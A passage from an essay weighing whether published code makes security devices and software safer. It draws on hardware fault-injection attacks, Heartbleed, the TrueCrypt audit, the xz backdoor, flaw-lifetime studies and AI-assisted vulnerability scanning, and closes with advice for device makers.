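Tangem did not deny that the attack works, but Nilov, in *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report*, calls the practical risk to everyday users "virtually non-existent" because the attacker needs the card, costly equipment and rare skills. He adds that nobody is known to have lost money to a laser attack on any hardware wallet, whereas exposed recovery phrases have cost owners billions. The Hacker News (2026) also reports Tangem's point that a card doesn't show how much money it controls, so a thief could spend $250,000 attacking a card that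 controls only $50.

These arguments are good for an ordinary owner but weaker for a company, because a thief who takes a card from the finance department has a fair idea of what it might be worth. The company would have to notice the loss and move its money before the thief got the card to a laboratory.

Nilov also explains why the firmware doesn't destroy its keys when it detects a possible attack. Most Tangem owners have no recovery phrase, so a false alarm could permanently lock them out of their money. This is a sensible reason not to erase the keys, but it doesn't explain why the firmware relied on a single check. The Donjon recommended checking the recovery state in several places, which wouldn't put anyone's money at risk. It also suggested that the card refuse any reset without the old password if the owner has switched recovery off.

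### Why the two attacks can't settle the question

| | TROPIC01 | Tangem card |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers chose the target | They read published code | They inferred a check from how password recovery works |
| Help from the maker | Samples with detectors that the researchers could switch off | None mentioned |
| Time to first success | About five weeks from the start of the project | Total not stated; about an hour once they had narrowed the search |
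| Equipment | More than €30,000, according to Tropic Square | About $250,000, according to the Donjon |
| Repeating the attack | About an hour on average | About two hours; it worked on all three cards |
| From private report to publication | About four months | About five months |
| Repair for units already sold | A change of settings that makes the attack slower | None |

The prices measure different things, so the roughly eightfold difference between them doesn't mean the closed card was that much more expensive to attack. Tropic Square gave a minimum for the specialized equipment, and the Donjon gave the cost of its whole setup. The Donjon may well have used much of the same equipment for both attacks, since both of its reports mention lasers from the same supplier.

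The times aren't comparable either. The Donjon calls the early work on Tangem's chip extensive but doesn't say when it began, and its researchers already knew the card from two earlier attacks. The researchers would probably have needed more than five weeks without the TROPIC01 code, but nobody knows how much more.

Tangem's and Tropic Square's products both have a flaw in permanent code that only new hardware will remove. The Hacker News contrasts Tangem, which can't change its cards, with Tropic Square, which was able to respond, but for people who already own the products, the difference is smaller than this suggests. Tropic Square's remedy is to switch off the mode in which the chip accepts new firmware. The Donjon tested five samples set up this way, forced the chip back into that mode with an additional fault, and still completed the attack in under an hour. Openness doesn't determine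 whether a device can be repaired, since a closed device can accept updates and an open one can have permanent code.

The tester also competes with both companies. Tangem sells rival wallets, and so does Trezor, whose sister company makes TROPIC01. In The Block's *Ledger researchers disclose Tangem card flaw* (2026), Tangem asks readers to keep in mind that the Donjon belongs to one of its largest competitors. Tropic Square confirmed one attack and Tangem didn't dispute that the other works, so the rivalry is no reason to doubt the attacks themselves. But they may not be a fair sample, because a company gains by publishing its successes against competitors and has little reason to publish its failures.

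A controlled comparison would give the same chip to two equally skilled teams and let only one read the code. It would also count the flaws that friendly readers found before the chip went on sale, because an attack on a finished product can't show how many earlier mistakes openness prevented. Anderson wanted a similar study of a program that split into open and closed versions. The two laser attacks support only the modest conclusion that published code can point attackers to a weak check and that a skilled team can find one without seeing the code.

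### A prize for breaking a chip

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, launched the RP2350, a general-purpose chip that costs about a dollar and is designed to run only firmware signed with the right key. It then offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from the chip within a month. It hoped to find and fix weaknesses before companies used the chip widely in secure products.

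Nobody claimed the prize in time. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company then doubled the prize, extended the deadline to the end of the year, and had four valid entries by then. It paid all four in full. An unclaimed prize is therefore weak evidence of security, since a buyer who had looked at the chip after the first month could easily have concluded that it was secure.

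One winner interrupted the power while the chip was reading its security settings, and another disturbed the voltage so that the chip skipped an instruction in its restart code. A team from the security firm IOActive used an ion beam to read the chip's permanent memory, though so far it could read bits only in pairs. Kévin Courdesses used a laser to make the chip check the signature on one program and run another. Hextree, a firm Raspberry Pi had hired separately, found a further attack using electromagnetic pulses. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), later presented at a security conference, describes all five attacks and suggests protections.

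Some of what they published also helps attackers. Courdesses built his own laser equipment on a limited budget, and *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025), which he wrote under his online name, includes the files for building another. Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated the cost of laser attacks and the effectiveness of its voltage detectors. Other chip designers may have made the same mistakes and can now correct them too.

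In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released a revised chip. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* states that the new version fixes four of the five weaknesses. The remaining one is in the permanent memory, and the company recommends storing secrets in a different form to address it. Raspberry Pi also stopped making the old version and withdrew its remaining stock from distributors. But it had already sold more than half a million of its own boards with the RP2350 chip, and no update can give those boards the new circuits.

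A better-equipped laboratory soon broke the repaired version. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes how the Donjon switched a permanently disabled debugging connection back on and read out a secret. Its equipment again cost about $250,000. The repairs still stopped several cheaper attacks, and the chip was never meant to match a secure element.

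A second challenge has gone better for Raspberry Pi. It offers $20,000 for recovering an encryption key by measuring the chip's power consumption. After almost six months without a winner, the company switched off one of the chip's protections to make the task easier and moved the deadline to 31 October 2026, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. One reader commented that the prize was too small to attract people with the necessary skills.

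Another reader asked whether the first challenge simply publicized ways to attack the chip. Eben Upton, who runs Raspberry Pi, agreed that it did, and said the best strategy may change as more vulnerable devices come into use. This fits Anderson's analysis. Inviting attacks does the least harm when few people own the chip and the next version is still being designed.

### OpenTitan

Developers worked on OpenTitan in the open for years before anyone could buy the chip. Google started the project in 2018 with lowRISC, a British nonprofit, and other partners to design an open chip that could serve as a computer's root of trust. According to OpenTitan's published history, the first chip's RTL was frozen in June 2023 and production began in February 2025. The first Chromebooks with the chip went on sale in March 2026, and Google planned to use it in its data centers later that year.

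Defenders therefore did a lot of work on the design before manufacture, when it is most useful. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports more than 275 contributors and 29,200 recorded changes to the code. More than 40,000 automatic tests run every night and cover over 90% of the design. This shows that companies can cooperate on a public design and still test it to commercial standards. It doesn't show that publishing a design attracts volunteers, because much of the work presumably came from engineers paid by the partners.

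Such tests can't show how a finished chip reacts to a laser, so the partners had Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, test both early samples and production chips. According to its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, the institute assumed a strong attacker with physical access, used a laser to cause faults, and measured the signals the chip gives off. The laboratory's site is certified at EAL7, according to the post, but that grade doesn't cover the chip.

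The project has published the test programs, and anyone with suitable equipment can use them on their own chips. Fraunhofer AISEC's announcement says the evaluation "led to several hardening measures" that will benefit future chips, but doesn't name them. Neither the post nor the announcement lists the weaknesses, the effort each attack took, or which improvements are in the chips already on sale. Someone who owns one of the first Chromebooks with the chip can read the chip's design, but can't tell from Fraunhofer's accounts which attacks succeeded against it.

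## Who reads open security software, and what they miss

OpenTitan's partners paid engineers to work on its design and a laboratory to attack it. Most open-source security software has had neither, and Guillemet, Ledger's chief technology officer, doubts that professionals will review code for free. Publishing a device's code protects its owner only if competent people read it and someone fixes the problems they find. Several of the worst failures in open security software are well documented, and they partly show how often that happens.

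### Debian's predictable keys

OpenSSL is a library that programs use to create keys and encrypt connections. In 2006 a developer at Debian used Valgrind, a tool that reports suspicious uses of memory, and got warnings about two lines in OpenSSL's random number generator. He asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing the lines and said he didn't know how this would affect the randomness. An OpenSSL developer replied that he was in favor of removing them if it helped with debugging.

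One of those lines fed unpredictable data into the generator. Without it, the generator's output depended almost entirely on the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program. On Debian this number was normally at most 32,768, so an attacker could compute every possible key of each type and size in advance. Even Coldcard's flawed generator had a trillion possibilities. Debian's mistake also exposed strong keys for DSA, a relative of ECDSA, if their owners had used them to sign on an affected computer, because the secret number *k* in each signature was predictable too.

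The faulty version entered Debian in September 2006. Weimer (2008) announced in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* on 13 May 2008 that Luciano Bello had discovered the problem and that it affected only Debian's version and systems based on it. The change had been public for 20 months. An expert who read OpenSSL's original code during that time would have found nothing wrong with those lines. Similarly, reviews of Xous don't cover what Foundation changed to make KeyOS.

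Openness helped more with the cleanup. Anyone could read the faulty code and generate the complete set of weak keys, so Debian could distribute blacklists that let computers reject those keys. But this couldn't protect secrets that had already leaked, and the Debian Wiki warned that passwords sent over connections set up with weak keys might be compromised as well.

### Heartbleed

On New Year's Eve 2011, a German volunteer, Robin Seggelmann, submitted a small feature to OpenSSL that lets two computers check that their connection still works. One computer sends a short text and states its length, and the other sends the text back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one character, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive about 64 kilobytes of whatever was next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or private keys. The fix compared the stated length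 with the size of the message that had arrived.

A second OpenSSL developer approved the feature without noticing the mistake. The project had 11 people, and Digital Trends reported that only one of them worked on it full time. Schneier (2014) wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used the library for free and none took the time to review the code after its release. The security researcher Kaminsky (2014) complained that finding the flaw shouldn't have taken heroism and years of waiting, since the new code visibly contained a length field. An experienced reviewer would check a length supplied by a stranger before almost anything else.

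Two teams found Heartbleed within about two weeks of each other. According to Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, Neel Mehta and his colleagues at Google found it on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it in early April by sending the software unexpected messages and watching its reactions, a method their chief executive described in International Business Times' *Heartbleed Bug*. Codenomicon's method also works on closed programs, so only Google's discovery can be credited to published code. After the flaw became public, attackers still used it to get into the network of Community Health Systems, an American hospital company that had not yet repaired the affected equipment, and took data on an estimated 4.5 million patients.

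### The TrueCrypt audit

TrueCrypt was a popular disk encryption program written by anonymous developers. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, users wondered whether an intelligence agency was behind it. The code had been public for years, but nobody had published a thorough review.

The cryptographer Matthew Green and the security engineer Kenn White started the Open Crypto Audit Project and asked the public to fund it. According to NCC Group, whose subsidiary iSEC Partners did the first part of the work, the project aimed to clarify TrueCrypt's license, produce builds that others could repeat, and have experts analyze the code. Xavier de Carné de Carnavalet, a researcher in Montreal, had already rebuilt the Windows version in October 2013 and explained the remaining differences from the official program, so the experts' conclusions about the code would apply to the program people ran.

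iSEC began in January 2014 and, according to The Hacker News (2015), found 11 problems of medium or low severity. Balducci, Devlin and Ritter (2015), in *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Cryptographic Review*, then examined the encryption. They found four more flaws and rated two of them as serious, but Threatpost reported that none let an attacker bypass the encryption. In one, TrueCrypt would carry on without warning if the Windows function that supplied random numbers failed to start. The auditors found no sign of a backdoor, though one of them told Threatpost that deliberate backdoors are difficult to identify.

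In September 2015 James Forshaw, a security researcher at Google, found two further flaws in TrueCrypt's Windows driver, which iSEC had examined. Either one would let a program already on the computer take full control of it. Competent, paid auditors had missed them, as the evaluators of Infineon's chips missed EUCLEAK. But outsiders could check the TrueCrypt auditors' work, unlike that of Infineon's evaluators. According to NCC Group, iSEC published its whole report except for the consultants' phone numbers. When the Fraunhofer Institute analyzed the program for Germany's security office, BSI, its researchers consulted iSEC's auditors and examined whether attackers could exploit the memory errors the auditors had reported (*Security Analysis of TrueCrypt*, 2015).

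TrueCrypt's developers had already abandoned the program in May 2014, between the two parts of the audit, and told users it was not secure, according to SecurityWeek. The developers of VeraCrypt, which is based on TrueCrypt's code, fixed the flaws Forshaw found. Guillemet is right that this sort of review costs money, but the users raised the money themselves and hired auditors without needing the maker's permission, which owners of a closed device can't do.

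### The xz backdoor

xz is a compression tool that comes with most Linux systems. For years Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone and without pay. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements in 2021. The following spring, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. The same attackers may well have run those accounts. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. He gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

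Two of those releases, 5.6.0 in February 2024 and 5.6.1 in March, contained a backdoor. Jia Tan had put most of it into the public repository inside two compressed files that looked like test data. The instructions for unpacking it and adding it to the finished program were only in the release archive, the package that Debian and other distributors download. As Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains, someone who looked at the repository would have seen nothing wrong. Release archives often contain long, automatically generated build scripts that aren't in the repository, so an altered one didn't stand out. A distributor who rebuilt xz from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

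Jia Tan also switched off one of xz's own security protections in some builds by adding a stray period to a short test program, which made the test fail every time. The change was in the public repository for about a month, and nobody noticed it until after the backdoor was discovered.

The xz backdoor targeted SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers. SSH doesn't need xz, but Debian and some other distributors had modified SSH to work with another system component, which loaded xz's library. The backdoor let anyone with a certain private key run commands on the server.

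Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor by accident. While measuring database performance, he noticed that SSH logins used a lot of processor time and took about half a second longer than usual, and he remembered some odd errors from Valgrind. As Freund (2024) describes in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, he first suspected Debian's package, then traced the problem to xz itself. Jia Tan had already changed the code to remove the Valgrind errors and had discussed these "fixes" in public, so Freund thought it more likely that Jia Tan was involved than that someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer.

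Freund published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the large Linux distributions had adopted either release in their stable versions. Because the code was public, he could trace a slow login to the malicious files without anyone's help. With a closed program, he might have reported the half-second delay to the maker and heard no more about it. But no reviewer had found the backdoor by reading the code, and a backdoor that caused less delay might have reached millions of servers. An approval device's firmware could have the same problem if its maker built it from downloaded archives while reviewers read the repositories.

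### How long flaws last

Alexopoulos and colleagues, in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), estimated how long flaws survive in large open-source projects. They estimated each flaw's age by using the version history to find when programmers wrote the lines that its fix changed. This method is unreliable for a single flaw, but the errors tend to even out over thousands. Flaws lasted about four years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to about seven in OpenSSL.

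The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a flaw's chance of being found in the coming year is about the same however long it has already survived. If the average lifetime is *L* years, the share of flaws that last longer than *t* years is exp(−*t*/*L*). With *L* = 4, about 61% of flaws last more than two years, 29% more than five and 8% more than ten. With OpenSSL's average of seven years, nearly three-quarters of flaws last longer than Heartbleed did.

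Later work broadly supports these findings. Jenny Guanni Qu's analysis of about 125,000 Linux kernel bugs, published in January 2026, found an average bug lifetime of 2.1 years, though it covered all bugs, not just security flaws. Vander Stoep's team at Google used the exponential pattern to estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. A maker of approval devices that keeps rewriting its payment screen therefore loses some of the benefit of earlier reviews.

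These averages include only flaws that somebody has found. *Project Glasswing* (Kearns, 2026) mentions two that an AI model had found by early April, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that five million automated tests had missed. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes another, in the programming language PHP, that dates from 2005. Discoveries like these raise the average lifetime even though they make the software safer. The averages also come from some of the world's most closely studied programs. If flaws in OpenSSL last seven years, a small maker can hardly count on volunteers to find the flaws in its firmware within the few years that people use the device.

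### Open and closed software compared

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Guido Schryen, 2011) compared published vulnerabilities in 17 widely used programs, some open and some closed. It found no evidence that openness was the main influence on security. How well a maker fixed flaws depended more on its policy than on whether it published its code.

Later comparisons mildly favor open software. In 2013 Coverity, a company whose tool searches source code for mistakes, counted 0.59 defects per thousand lines in open-source programs and 0.72 in commercial ones. But its customers aren't a fair sample of closed software, and the tool had failed to detect Heartbleed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, offers a better comparison because it gives everyone the same deadline for fixes. For flaws it reported between 2019 and 2021, Linux developers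 took 25 days on average to fix them, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. However, Linux is one of the best-supported open projects, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly a library with only one maintainer would be fixed.

Counting published vulnerabilities can't settle whether open or closed software is safer. A fair comparison would have to measure the flaws that remain, which nobody can count. A program with many published vulnerabilities may be badly written, or it may have had many careful readers. Makers of closed software can also repair a flaw without telling anyone. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the public AI statistics omit flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products with AI and quietly patch.

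### AI models that read the code

By 2026, AI could supply much of the expert reading that OpenSSL had lacked. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one academic benchmark, models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models to look for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser.

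Another flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library known for its security and used in billions of devices. Anthropic's model found a way to forge the certificates that computers use to check that they are talking to the real bank or email provider. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Its public dashboard gives the totals by 2 November 2026.

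| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Some of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic (2026) calls the number of repairs a lagging indicator. But the firms had also confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than the review process had passed on to maintainers. Anthropic says it and its partners lack the capacity to report every flaw they confirm. Attackers with a similar model could find the same flaws without waiting for them to be reviewed or reported.

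VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts only 217 repairs and notes that attackers have used just two of the 442 officially numbered vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, took the 217 from a status label in Anthropic's records. Cornelißen explains that the 629 also includes repairs that maintainers released without answering the report. Two used vulnerabilities out of 442 is not obviously a poor result, since the purpose was to find the flaws before attackers used them.

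VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published AI reports did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of one set of findings as serious, while maintainers agreed for only 51.3%. Anthropic says some maintainers have asked it to slow down. A report can take hours to check even when it turns out to be wrong, and on many projects a volunteer like Collin does the checking.

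Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is encouraging for device makers with their own programmers, but they can't as easily repair libraries that others wrote.

### PHP2Shell

PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let strangers run their own code on a web server. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that researchers at the security firm Calif had found them in August through an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to its cybersecurity models.

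In 2024 the German government's Sovereign Tech Fund had already paid for an audit of PHP's code by the security company Quarkslab. The audit took almost two months and found 27 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. Follow-up work uncovered early signs of the problem behind one of the PHP2Shell flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem since then.

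The review had therefore found the problem, but the project hadn't fixed it. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from OpenSSF, a foundation that supports open-source security, explains that a safe repair required difficult choices about compatibility and third-party extensions. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, blamed a lack of resources and weaknesses in how the project made decisions. AI made it dangerous to postpone fixing such a problem, because someone else was now likely to find it.

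The companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the repairs were ready, but word got out shortly beforehand. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reported that several security firms saw attempted attacks before the repairs were released. A week later Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had taken over 24 firewalls (devices that protect networks), presumably because the firewalls' makers had built PHP into them. The damage seems to have been smaller than many feared, and in December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. Several large websites had gone offline as a precaution, which may be one reason there weren't more victims.

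### Closing the source in response

If AI finds flaws in public code faster than people can repair them, a maker might prefer to hide the code. Cal.com, which makes appointment-scheduling software, closed its main codebase in April 2026, citing AI-assisted attacks. Closing code doesn't appear to have become the norm. PHP stayed open, and curl has become more open in one respect. Since 26 October, its developers have accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, because they can't handle so many in private.

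Closing the source of a program that has been public for years achieves little at first, because attackers can keep the old copy and most of the code will stay the same for some time. AI models can also analyze compiled programs, though with more effort. Secrecy would delay attackers more for new firmware locked inside a chip. But it would also prevent everyone except the maker and its chosen auditors from examining the firmware with AI models, and Anderson's comparison of open and closed systems suggests that this does more harm as outsiders do more of the testing.

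### What device makers and buyers can do

Before buying an approval device, the firm with the $4,800 invoice should find out who has read the device's code, which version they read, and whether the maker fixed the problems they found. The firm doesn't need an expert for this if the maker has published the answers.

A small maker can't rely on volunteers, so it should pay for audits and have AI models check its code before each release. Customers who distrust auditors chosen by the maker can pool their money to hire their own, as TrueCrypt's users did. Above all, auditors should trace the randomness from its source to the finished key, and the account number from the incoming message to the screen. In both Debian and Coldcard, a good source of randomness never reached the keys.

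After repairing anything dangerous, the maker should publish the auditors' full report, including what they didn't have time to examine. If the maker says only that a device "passed an audit", the bookkeeper can't tell whether anyone looked at the payment screen. The report should also give the Git hash of the audited code and the hash of the finished program. Then anyone can see what has changed since the audit, and the next auditors can start from there. This comparison is difficult for Passport Prime because Keylabs audited the device in 2025 and the public code dates from March 2026.

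Each outside library adds code that the device's own programmers may never read. SSH got a backdoor through a compression library it didn't need. Makers should remove libraries they can do without, list the exact version of each one they keep, and build those from the repositories that reviewers read. With such a list, an owner could have learned within minutes whether the wolfSSL flaw affected her device. A list would also have helped owners of the firewalls that ran PHP.

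Makers should also help the people who write those libraries. Money would let a maintainer like Collin spend more time on the work or pay someone trustworthy to share it. A tested repair is worth more than another report. In *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic recommends its scanning service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which leaves out those that need help most. Others have begun to provide repairs as well. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a project at Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, had fixed 400 open-source vulnerabilities by October.

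A fix in the library also has to reach the device in the bookkeeper's drawer, and it may not. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses security fixes that developers add to a project's main code but not to the versions people use. Such a fix can make matters worse, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. The maker of an approval device should check for missing fixes before each release, and the device should refuse to install older firmware with known flaws. If the payment service checks the device's attestation, it can warn the bookkeeper that an update is due and, after a reasonable time, stop accepting approvals from the old version.

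Urgent updates conflict with the advice to wait until someone independent has rebuilt a release. The maker could give a few trusted rebuilders the code a day early so they can publish their results with the update. This group should be small, because each person who knows about the flaw makes a leak more likely, as PHP's developers found out.

Finally, the maker may go out of business or lose interest, as TrueCrypt's developers did. Other programmers could continue from the published code, but Passport Prime would reject their fixes unless Foundation first handed over its signing keys or let owners install their own.
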